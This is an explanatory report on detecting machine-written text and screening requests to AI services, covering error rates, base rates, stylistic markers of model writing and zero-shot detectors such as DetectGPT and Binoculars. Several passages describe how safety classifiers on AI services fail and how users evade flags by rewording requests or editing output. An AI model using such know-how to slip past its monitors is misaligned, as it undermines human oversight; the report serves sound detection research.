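# Detecting machine-generated text and unusual requests: how well classifiers generalise and what false positives cost

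## What a detector does and how its errors are counted

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. Teachers run detectors on essays, and online shops have reason to run them on product reviews. Companies that offer AI models to the public run related programs on incoming requests to find the few that ask for something harmful or depart from normal use.

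A classifier for harmful requests looks for behaviour that someone has listed in advance as unwanted, while an anomaly detector flags anything unusual for a user or system, harmful or not. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same distinction in computer security, where programs search activity logs for break-ins.

### Scores and thresholds

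Essay checking and request screening have the same structure. A detector turns its input (an essay, a request, an account's history) into a numerical score and flags any input that scores at or above a threshold someone has chosen. A person or another program then acts on the flag, perhaps by opening a misconduct case or refusing the request.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical request classifier from the AI company Reflection. The classifier gives each message 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and by default flags the message if any score reaches 0.5. A team with too few reviewers can raise this threshold so that fewer messages are flagged.

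A detector's score between 0 and 1 is often not a probability, even though it looks like one. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who pastes in an essay and gets back "98% AI-generated". That figure could be a rescaled model output, a percentile against some reference collection, or the fraction of sentences that resemble AI writing. Different detectors also use different scales. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that, at a threshold of 0.5 on the public benchmark RAID, the 2019 detector GLTR flagged 99.3% of the human texts, while the newer Binoculars flagged none. Interpreting a score of 0.6 therefore requires measuring how that particular detector behaves around 0.6.

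Many scores for text rely on a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "so long and thanks for". To generate text, a program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The model can also compute the probability of each word in an existing text, such as an essay. Perplexity is the usual measure of how unpredictable a text is for a model, and it is low when most of these probabilities are high.

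*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) defines a watermark as a signal that the generator adds to its text, by using a secret key to change how it picks words, so that a detector with the key can later test for it. The test works only on text from a generator that applied the watermark. This is one reason Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) left watermarks out of their comparison in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*. The subject here is also detection without watermarks.

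### Two kinds of error

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts, or of legitimate requests, that a detector flags. The false-negative rate (FNR), or miss rate, is the share of machine-generated texts, or of harmful requests, that it fails to flag. Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of those texts or requests that it does flag, which equals one minus the miss rate.

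Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write the two error rates in terms of the score s, the threshold τ, and a label y that is 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one:

FPR(τ) = Pr[s ≥ τ | y = 0]

FNR(τ) = Pr[s < τ | y = 1]

The FPR is a fraction of human texts only, and the FNR a fraction of machine texts only, so neither depends on how many texts of the other kind there are. Raising the threshold τ never raises the FPR and never lowers the FNR. Moving the threshold therefore trades one error for the other, and the right tradeoff depends on how much harm each error does. Reducing both error rates at once requires a better score.

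How good could a score get? Schnell works this out for an idealised case. Suppose we knew the exact probability P_H(x) that the human source would produce a text x, and the probability P_A(x) that the AI source would, and suppose half of all texts came from each. The best possible rule is to pick whichever source makes the text more probable. Its average error is

½ × [1 − TV(P_H, P_A)]

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce every text with equal probability and 1 if no text could come from both. Any overlap between the sources leaves some error that no cleverer algorithm can remove. This is a limit in principle, and it says little about how well detectors do today, since nobody knows either distribution. Schnell also doubts that there is a single P_H to know: a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft are hardly samples from one source.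 A longer text may also contain more evidence, and so allow a lower error.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Researchers often want to compare detectors without committing to a threshold, and the usual measure for that is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To get it, plot recall against FPR as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its laxest, and take the area under the curve. In the notation of *WaveDetect* (2026), with TPR for recall,

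AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(FPR) d(FPR)

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human text. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a detector that separates the two perfectly.

AUROC averages the true positive rate over every FPR from 0 to 1, but almost nobody would operate a detector over most of that range. A school would soon drop a detector that wrongly flagged 40% of its honest students. If the school can tolerate at most 1%, only the first hundredth of the horizontal axis matters, yet performance over the rest can still raise the AUROC. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of human texts (legal boilerplate, say) score above every machine text, while the other 98% score below every machine text. The AUROC is an excellent 0.98, but any threshold low enough to catch a machine text also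 flags all the boilerplate, so a detector limited to flagging 1% of human texts catches no machine texts.

Real detectors show a milder version of this problem. Tufts and colleagues tested seven detectors on tasks and generators that were new to the detectors. On one task, a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught less than 20% of the machine text at a 1% FPR. Over the whole dataset, LogRank had a clearly better AUROC than PHD (0.78 against 0.68), but at a 1% FPR LogRank caught 9% of the machine text and PHD caught 8%. AUROC correlated most closely with recall at FPRs between 40% and 60%, which are too high for practical use.

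Those detectors and generators date from 2024 or before, but a more recent test shows the same problem with the measure. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) tested FastDetectGPT, a detector that uses an existing language model to score text, on output from four small open-weight models. On text that the models had written from scratch, its AUROC was 0.990 and its recall at a 1% FPR was 91.2%. On human text that the models had rewritten, its AUROC was still 0.874, but its recall was 30.8%. A reader who saw only the AUROCs would not know that recall had fallen by about two thirds.

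The better practice is to fix the false positive rate (FPR) first. "Recall at 1% FPR" is the share of machine texts a detector catches when the tester sets its threshold to flag 1% of human texts.

Request classifiers should also be compared at a fixed false positive rate. Ovalle and colleagues compared their classifier, Iris, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to give verdicts on requests. The two were almost level on F1, another single-number summary of accuracy, at 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%, a gap that would be hard to guess from their F1 scores. Ovalle and colleagues attribute it to a reasoning model's verdict probabilities clustering near 0 and 1, so that raising the threshold far enough to remove the false alarms also removes many correct flags. The benchmark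 is Reflection's own, so the size of Iris's lead deserves some caution.

### Precision and the base rate

Recall and FPR describe what a detector does when we already know who wrote the text. An instructor with a flagged essay knows only that the detector flagged it, and wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. That likelihood is the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that really are machine-written or harmful.

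Precision depends on the base rate r, the share of all items that are machine-written or harmful before any detector looks at them. The link is Bayes' rule, which *PhreshPhish* (2025), a study of phishing websites, gives in this form, with R for recall:

precision = (R × r) / (R × r + FPR × (1 − r))

The numerator is the share of all items that are correctly flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are falsely flagged. For a given detector, R and FPR do not change with r, so precision falls as r falls.

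Two illustrative examples show how far it can fall. Take 10,000 essays, of which 10% are machine-written, and a detector with 95% recall and a 1% FPR. It correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 machine-written essays and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human ones. Precision is 950 out of 1,040, or 91%. (That still leaves 90 people who wrote their own essays and now have to explain themselves.)

An AI service might receive 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with the same 95% recall and a much lower FPR of 0.05% would catch 95 of the harmful requests, but it would also flag about 5,000 legitimate ones, so its precision would be about 2%.

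It may seem odd that the detector with the far lower FPR gives the far worse flags. Writing Bayes' rule as odds makes the reason easier to see:

correct flags : false flags = (R / FPR) × (r / (1 − r))

For the essays this is 95 × 1/9, or between 10 and 11 correct flags for each false one. For the requests, R / FPR is 1,900, so a flag is twenty times stronger as evidence. But the odds before any flag are about 1 to 100,000 instead of 1 to 9, which more than cancels the improvement. Better recall would barely help, because even a detector that caught all 100 harmful requests would have a precision of about 2%. For half the flags to be right, the FPR would have to fall to roughly one in 100,000.

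The 0.05% in the second example matches the refusal rate on production traffic that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for a classifier system from the AI company Anthropic. A refusal rate includes correct refusals, but it is close to the FPR if harmful requests are very rare. The 100 harmful requests in the example are invented.

Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in 1999. He assumed a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%, and an FPR of 1 in 1,000 gives about 2%. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore the alarm at the lower precision, which makes false alarms the limiting factor for the whole system.

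Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are AI-generated. In Schnell's example, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% FPR has a precision of about 16% if 1% of essays are AI-generated and 95% if half of them are. Many test sets are about half AI-generated, so their precision figures can be far too high for settings where such text is rarer. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also calculates precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

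*Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, cites earlier results on real user messages, a few percent of which were harmful. Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.7% on those messages, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had 11.4%. The test sets in *Baszta* are 43.7% and 100% harmful, and a classifier that flags very readily can get a good F1 on them. A ranking of classifiers on one kind of data therefore doesn't hold on the other.

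Operators rarely know the base rate accurately. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests running the detector only at high-stakes moments, such as a large money transfer, when attacks make up a larger share of the cases it examines.

### When the data change

A change in the base rate alone changes precision but not recall or FPR. Recall and FPR are measured on particular test data, so they can change under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift has three main sources.

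New generators mostly affect recall, since a detector built on the output of last year's models may miss text from this year's. New kinds of human text mostly affect the FPR. For this reason, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which estimates how much of the web is AI-written, measures the two error rates on separate data. Thresholds that gave a 1% FPR on benchmark human text gave a higher rate on web pages. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector.

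The same effect occurs with requests, even between two collections of ordinary chat. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each safety monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless messages from one public collection, WildChat. With the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from another, LMSYS-Chat. In the essay example above, raising the FPR from 1% to 3.6% would increase false flags from 90 to 324 and lower precision from 91% to about 75%.

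The remaining source is people who adapt, and they can affect both rates. Someone who wants to avoid a flag may edit a model's output or reword a request, which lowers recall. Schnell notes that human writers adapt to AI tools. If their prose becomes more like that of the models, the FPR may rise even when nobody is trying to evade detection. An operator can collect samples from a new generator or genre and measure the detector again. Adaptation is harder to test for in advance because some of it is a reaction to the detector and starts only once the detector is in use.

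## How language-model writing differs from human writing

A detector can separate human text from machine text only if they differ in some measurable way. Language models overuse certain words and grammatical constructions, and their texts resemble one another more than human texts do. Most of these patterns seem to come from the last stage of a model's training, which helps explain why they vary between companies and change over time.

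### Vocabulary

The best-known evidence on vocabulary comes from *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), in which Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues tracked word use in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. They adapted their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compare the deaths in a year with the number predicted from earlier years. The method doesn't require knowing which abstracts a model helped to write.

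For each word, let p be the share of 2024 abstracts that contain it at least once. The expected share q comes from 2021 and 2022, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could already have affected the 2023 figures:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

The formula extends a word's growth between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. For example, a word that rose from 1.0% to 1.1% of abstracts has an expected share of 1.3% in 2024. If a word was in decline, its expected share stays at the 2022 level, which keeps estimates of excess use conservative.

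Kobak and colleagues then compared each word's observed frequency, p, with its expected frequency, q, using the gap δ = p − q and the ratio r = p / q. The ratio is useful for finding excess use of rare words, such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and the gap is useful for common words, such as "potential", which appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. In 2024, 454 words passed the threshold for excess use, compared with 190 in 2021. The 2021 words were nearly all related to the pandemic, whereas 379 of the 2024 words were style words, two thirds of them verbs. New research topics can explain a rise in words like "remdesivir", but they are unlikely to explain a rise in style words like "showcasing".

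If language models caused the rise in the use of the word "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a list, instead of just one word, raises this minimum. A list of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6% and a separate list of ten common ones gave 13.4%, so Kobak and colleagues put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%.

The true share was probably much higher, since a model can edit an abstract without adding any listed word. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this. Suppose a model helped with a share β of documents, and a share m of those contain the word. Then

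p = (1 − β) × q + β × m

and, because m cannot exceed 1,

β ≥ (p − q) / (1 − q)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. Dividing the 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word gives a minimum of about 25% for the share that were model-assisted. If the word list is long enough that nearly every assisted document contains at least one word from it, the minimum approaches the true share. By this method, 89% of full papers showed signs of model writing or editing by the end of 2025. The estimate depends on projecting human usage three years past the last unaffected data, though surveys of researchers suggest similarly wide use.

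This evidence does not identify which individual abstracts were written with a model's help. A third of abstracts would contain "these" without any such help, so a detector that flagged every abstract containing the word would have a false-positive rate of about 33%.

### Grammar and rhetoric

Grammatical habits occur in almost every sentence, so they give more evidence per document than a few marker words. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave the first passage to six models, asked each to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the human author's second passage, so topic and genre were nearly the same. They compared the texts on 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber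 developed to describe how kinds of English differ.

OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations (nouns such as "development" and "robustness") at 2.1 times the human rate, and passives that name no agent at about half the human rate. This makes its prose dense and noun-heavy, even where the original was informal. GPT-4o also did not adapt its vocabulary to the genre. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs, although a word that might go unnoticed in a novel is odd in a newspaper report.

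A classifier that used only these features to identify which of seven sources (people or one of the six models) wrote a text was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes were between larger and smaller versions of the same model. It labelled 4.2% of machine texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as machine-written, so the signal is strong but far from reliable enough to justify accusing a student. Accuracy dropped sharply when Reinhart and colleagues tried classifiers of this type on scientific abstracts written by an older model, GPT-3.5.

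Those models date from 2024, but later work finds a similar shift. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with a model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. It attributes the drop in pronouns to a loss of first-person argument from experience. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while people revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

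The differences are smaller in scientific prose. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) fitted a statistical model to linguistic features of scientific texts and reached an AUROC of only 0.65. Scientists already write densely and impersonally, which probably makes a language model's writing less distinctive.

### Uniformity

Language models also reuse wording, both within a text and across texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a wider range of words and phrases than models do. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in its large machine-written corpus and 870 times in the human one.

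A detector that relied on narrow vocabulary alone as a sign of AI writing would be unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared human peer reviews with reviews from 12 models and found that the ratio of distinct words to total words was highest for people, at 0.73 against 0.57 to 0.70. But this ratio falls as a text gets longer and common words recur, and the human reviews averaged 155 words while the models' averages ranged from 194 to 516. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found a wider vocabulary after language models arrived.

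The evidence that documents become more alike is firmer. Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models polished Reddit posts and research papers from before ChatGPT, and 87% of the scores for similarity in meaning between original and rewrite were above 0.95. So a text can keep a person's ideas almost intact even when its style is largely the model's.

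### Where the style comes from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and judgements about which answers are better.

The recognisable style of language models comes mainly from post-training. Reinhart and colleagues found that base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the post-trained versions were further from those rates. Bigger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

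In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) took openings from human essays, news articles, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. For each opening, they compared three continuations of similar length: one by the human author, one from a base model and one from the post-trained version of that base model.

One measure was overlap with existing text. For each word position i in a continuation of N words, they found the length ℓᵢ of the longest run of words starting there that also occurs verbatim in a huge collection of text, nearly all from before 2023. The average is

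ρ = (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ

For news, ρ was 11.7 words for the human continuations, 7.8 for the base models and 5.3 for the post-trained models. The order was the same in all five genres. The human figure may be inflated because the collection could contain some of the articles being tested, but this doesn't affect the comparison between base and post-trained models.

The other measure was how often existing detectors flagged each kind of text. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of post-trained output and 9.2% of base output. GPTZero, also commercial, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Part of the difference came from the prompts, since the post-trained models received an instruction and the base models received raw text. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same raw text, the flag rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for the post-trained models.

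Anand and colleagues then traced part of the style to a single direction in the models' activations, the numbers that carry a model's intermediate results from layer to layer as it processes text. A direction is a pattern in these numbers, and this one is stronger in the post-trained model than in its base. Suppressing it cut Pangram's flagging rate by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of 11 models. As a check, they also suppressed random directions in four of the models, which changed the rate by at most 1.6 points.

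In three of the other four models, the rate fell by less than 10 points, so the result doesn't show that AI style is a single removable feature. A model acting as judge also scored the altered text about three quarters of a point lower on five-point scales for fluency and relevance. Removing the pattern evidently removes some of the quality that post-training adds.

It is less clear which step of post-training matters most. In the Llama-based Tulu models, suppression worked best right after the first step, training on example answers, where it lowered the share of college essays that Pangram flagged by 51 percentage points. After the next step it had no effect on those essays, although Pangram still flagged 99% of the finished model's output. Later training seems to have made the style harder to remove but no less detectable. In the OLMo models, the effect of suppression did not peak after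 the first step.

Some detectors can identify base-model text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) tested its own detector on eight variants of OLMo-3-7B, and accuracy was lowest on the base model but still 97.33%. Pangram's low detection rate on base-model text may be partly because it was built to find the kind of text people submit, and hardly anyone submits base-model output.

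### Telling generators apart

If post-training creates much of the style, models from companies that post-train differently should write in different styles. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), for example, counted em dashes in about 240,000 words from 12 post-trained models. Meta's Llama models produced none, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced many.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured how well such differences identify a text's source. They generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 labs, then asked leading models to name the source of each text without a list of candidates. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight labs. It rarely named the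 exact model. For models released in 2026, it did so once in 1,792 texts, and it usually named an older model from the same lab instead.

The explanations given with these answers describe fairly consistent habits. GPT texts hedge their claims, rely on aphorisms and omit the comma before "and" in a list. Claude's tend to end quietly and have spaces around their dashes, while Gemini's use strings of adjectives and stock phrases. The models produced these explanations themselves, so the explanations may not reflect how they actually reached their answers.

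The three strongest models wrongly attributed at least 89% of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. A likely reason is distillation, or training one model on another's output. A model trained to predict Claude's text learns to give high probability to the words and constructions Claude uses often, so it picks up Claude's style as well as the content. Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling Claude.

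A model may simply guess a famous lab when the style is unfamiliar. Desai and colleagues think this accounts for most of the open models' texts that were credited to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 seem to be exceptions, because the reasons given for the attributions cite specific Claude traits, such as dry wit, far more often than for earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 had also correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts from Kimi K2.5, an earlier release. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. Text from a new model may therefore resemble text a detector has already seen if the new model learned from an older one.

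### Changing models and changing writers

Marker words can go out of date quickly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* found that "delve" spiked in 2024 in the conference papers it examined and had declined by 2026. Authors may have started deleting a word that had become notorious, or newer models may simply produce it less. The shift towards denser word choice, which nobody was trying to hide, did not reverse.

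In biomedical papers, less conspicuous markers seem to last longer. Holzwarth and colleagues reused the 379 style words from 2024 and found that almost all were still above their 2022 levels in 2025 abstracts. Besides "delves", the list includes "potential" and "these", and few authors would think to remove "these".

Human writing is changing too, which is harder to measure because a published text doesn't show whether its author chose a word or accepted it from a model. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) illustrates the problem with 146,239 press releases from US congressional offices. Em dash frequency was flat through 2024 and rose in 2025. Among 262 offices with enough releases to compare, 75.6% used more em dashes in 2023–2025 than in 2021–2022. Staff may have drafted with AI or picked up the habit from reading AI-generated text.

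Speech is a cleaner test of whether people are adopting AI vocabulary, since they seldom talk from a model's draft. Kobak and colleagues and Holzwarth and colleagues both cite early evidence that this vocabulary has entered spoken language, but they expect the effect to be smaller and slower than that of direct AI editing. Axios (2026) reports research in which AI use made people's speech, as well as their writing, more standardised. Some writers now deliberately avoid the marker words, and Holzwarth and colleagues consider it unclear whether imitation or avoidance has the stronger effect.

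## Scoring text by how predictable it is to a language model

Many features of machine-generated text, such as stock phrases and favourite constructions, make it easier for another language model to predict. Zero-shot detectors measure this predictability using an existing language model, without training it on labelled examples of human and machine text. They therefore don't need retraining when a new generator appears, but someone still has to choose a threshold, usually by scoring texts of known origin.

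### Perplexity

The perplexity of a text x of N words comes from the probabilities that the scoring model gives to those words:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

The surprise of a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Surprise is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the text. A perplexity of 25 means that each word was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 25 equally likely words.

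In an invented example, a model gives the five words of "The capybara studied distant galaxies" the probabilities 0.2, 0.001, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.5. The words' surprises are then 1.61, 6.91, 3.00, 3.91 and 0.69. These average 3.22, so the perplexity is e^3.22, or about 25.

The simplest zero-shot detector flags any text with a low enough perplexity. But an odd topic raises perplexity whether a person or a machine wrote the sentence. In the example, "capybara" supplies over 40% of the total surprise, and replacing it with a word of probability 0.01 would lower the perplexity to about 16, even if nothing else changed.

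### GLTR: the rank of each word

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) uses ranks as well as probabilities. At each position, the tool sorts every possible next word from most to least probable and finds where the actual word falls. It colours the word green if it is in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. Ranks reflect some of the context that raw probabilities miss, since a word with a probability of 0.02 may be the most probable option where many words would fit, but far less probable than the top word where one word is nearly certain.

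The method assumes that generators mostly pick from the top of the list, because text drawn from further down tends to lose coherence. Gehrmann and colleagues checked this on 300 articles, half of them from GPT-2 and the Washington Post's automated reporting system. Human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often. A classifier given the share of words in each colour reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability. (LogRank, one of the detectors that Tufts and colleagues tested, averages the logarithm of the ranks instead of counting colours.)

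GLTR helped human readers, as intended. In the study, 35 students identified the source of a text correctly 54% of the time without the colours and 72% of the time with them. The study also found that people choose unlikely words even where the model's predictions are concentrated on a few candidates. Later detectors rely much more on comparing the word a writer chose with the range of likely words in that context.

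### DetectGPT: comparing a text with altered versions

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, asked how a text's probability changes under small edits. A generator has, in effect, already selected wording that its model rates highly, so most edits make the text less probable. A person's wording went through no such selection, and an edit may move its probability either way. If p(x) is the probability of the whole text and x̃ an edited version, the score is

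d(x) = ln p(x) − average of ln p(x̃)

DetectGPT edits a text by blanking out random two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone, then using a second model, T5, to fill the gaps. It makes about 100 edited versions this way, averages their scores and divides d by the standard deviation of those scores. Most edited versions of a text about a capybara still mention the capybara, so subtracting the average score removes much of the effect of the topic.

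DetectGPT identified news articles written by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. That result depended on scoring the text with the model that wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues found lower accuracy when they scored with a different model, as anyone checking an essay usually has to do.

### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing each word with its alternatives

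DetectGPT is also slow. Changing one word changes the context of every later word, so the scoring model has to process each of the 100 edited versions from scratch. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoided this by leaving the text alone. At each position they keep the original preceding words and ask what else could have come next. One pass through the text gives the probabilities of all the alternatives at every position. The score is

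d(x) = (ln p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the average log-probability of versions built from randomly drawn alternatives, and σ is their standard deviation. Machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0. A set of tests that took DetectGPT about 22 hours took the new method four minutes.

If the same model draws the alternatives and scores them, the numerator is the average surprise of words sampled from the model minus the surprise of the words in the text. A high score means that the writer's words are more predictable than the model's samples would be, on average, in the same context.

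The change also improved accuracy. On GPT-4 text scored by smaller open models, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.62 for DetectGPT and 0.82 for plain average log-probability, the simpler method that DetectGPT had improved on. On stories written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% at a 1% FPR.

### Binoculars: dividing by a second model's expectation

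Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call the effect of an unusual topic "the capybara problem". A paragraph about a capybara astrophysicist is predictable given a prompt that asks for one, but a detector normally scores the answer without the prompt, which makes the paragraph very surprising to the model.

Their detector, Binoculars, estimates how much surprise the context should produce and divides by it. It runs two closely related models over the text, by default two versions of Falcon-7B. At each position, it works out the average surprise under model 2 if the next word came from model 1's predictions. The average of this over the text is the log cross-perplexity:

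ln XPPL(x) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × ln p₂(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where v runs over every possible next word. The Binoculars score is

B(x) = ln PPL(x) / ln XPPL(x)

so the division is between logarithms, that is, between actual and expected average surprise.

In the table below, a second sentence joins the capybara. All the numbers are invented, and the two sentences have exactly the same perplexity.

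| Word | Probability | Surprise | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 | 4.0 |
| capybara | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.0 |
| studied | 0.05 | 3.00 | 5.0 |
| distant | 0.02 | 3.91 | 4.0 |
| galaxies | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | | **3.22** | **4.0** |
| Happy | 0.002 | 6.21 | 4.0 |
| birthday | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| to | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| my | 0.2 | 1.61 | 3.0 |
| accountant | 0.001 | 6.91 | 4.5 |
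| **Average** | | **3.22** | **3.0** |

The capybara sentence scores 3.22 / 4.0 = 0.81 and the birthday sentence scores 3.22 / 3.0 = 1.07. Binoculars flags scores below 0.901, so it would flag only the first. Once "capybara" is in the text, the models have little idea what comes next and their predictions spread over many words. Against that background, "studied" and "distant" are fairly safe choices. "Happy birthday to my" leaves less room, and "accountant" is a surprise even so. Perplexity alone can't tell these cases apart. (Five words would be far too few in practice.)

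Fast-DetectGPT makes nearly the same comparison by subtraction. With these figures, its numerator would be about 3.9 for the capybara sentence and −1.1 for the birthday sentence.

A GPT-4 paragraph about a capybara astrophysicist was less predictable to Falcon than the average human text, yet its Binoculars score was 0.73, well inside the machine range. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT text in news, stories and student essays, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Those tests used ordinary output from 2023 generators, and later results have been much less favourable.

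### Which direction the score runs

All of these methods rely on the assumption that machine text is more predictable than human text. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) tested this in *Detecting the Machine*, using two collections of English answers to questions. One pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and the other pairs answers from a Reddit forum with Mistral-7B's. The researchers matched human and machine answers for length to within 20%, then measured perplexity with five older scoring models: three sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-Neo.

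Machine text was more predictable in every combination, with a median perplexity between 0.24 and 0.45 times that of human text. With the smallest GPT-2, for example, the median was 11.4 for ChatGPT text compared with 44.3 for human text, and 18.0 for Mistral text compared with 40.4 for human text. Flagging text with low perplexity gave AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.93, and a larger scoring model didn't reliably help.

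Baidya and colleagues found that machine text was easier to predict than human text, the same pattern GLTR relied on in 2019. They call this a "polarity inversion", meaning that a detector that treats high perplexity as the sign of a machine would do worse than chance. The term could easily be misread to mean that machine text had become harder to predict than human text. The result comes from one genre and from generators that were already old in 2026.

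Some apparent reversals come only from how a score is defined. *DACTYL* (2025) explains that Binoculars gives human text the higher scores, so a tester has to multiply them by −1 before computing an AUROC for machine text. Other signals vary with the model that wrote the text. In Bao and colleagues' tests, average entropy (the expected surprise on its own) had an AUROC near 0.5 on text from open models but 0.27, much worse than guessing, on text from ChatGPT.

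### Failures that follow from the mechanism

A predictability score measures how easily a language model could have produced a text, so famous texts that models have memorised can look machine-generated. The US Constitution has a Binoculars score of 0.76, and Hans and colleagues found that three of the 11 famous texts they tried fell on the machine side of the threshold. Flagging such texts could be acceptable in a plagiarism check, as they point out, but it would be a mistake when filtering machine text out of a collection.

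Dividing by the expected surprise may not protect such texts, even though the expected surprise is also low when the next word is easy to predict. If both models give the right word a probability of 0.95 and spread the remaining 0.05 evenly over 20 others, the right word has a surprise of 0.05. The expected surprise is about 0.35, because it includes the small chance of a very surprising word. The ratio is about 0.15, so a text made up of such words would score far below 0.901.

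Human writing also scores as predictable when the writer keeps choosing the most expected word, as people do in a standard contract clause or a simple set of instructions. Plain vocabulary could have a similar effect, which is one reason for the concern about non-native writers. The method can still work on specialised prose, though. *WaveDetect* measured AUROCs for Binoculars of 0.95 on medical text and 0.90 on legal text.

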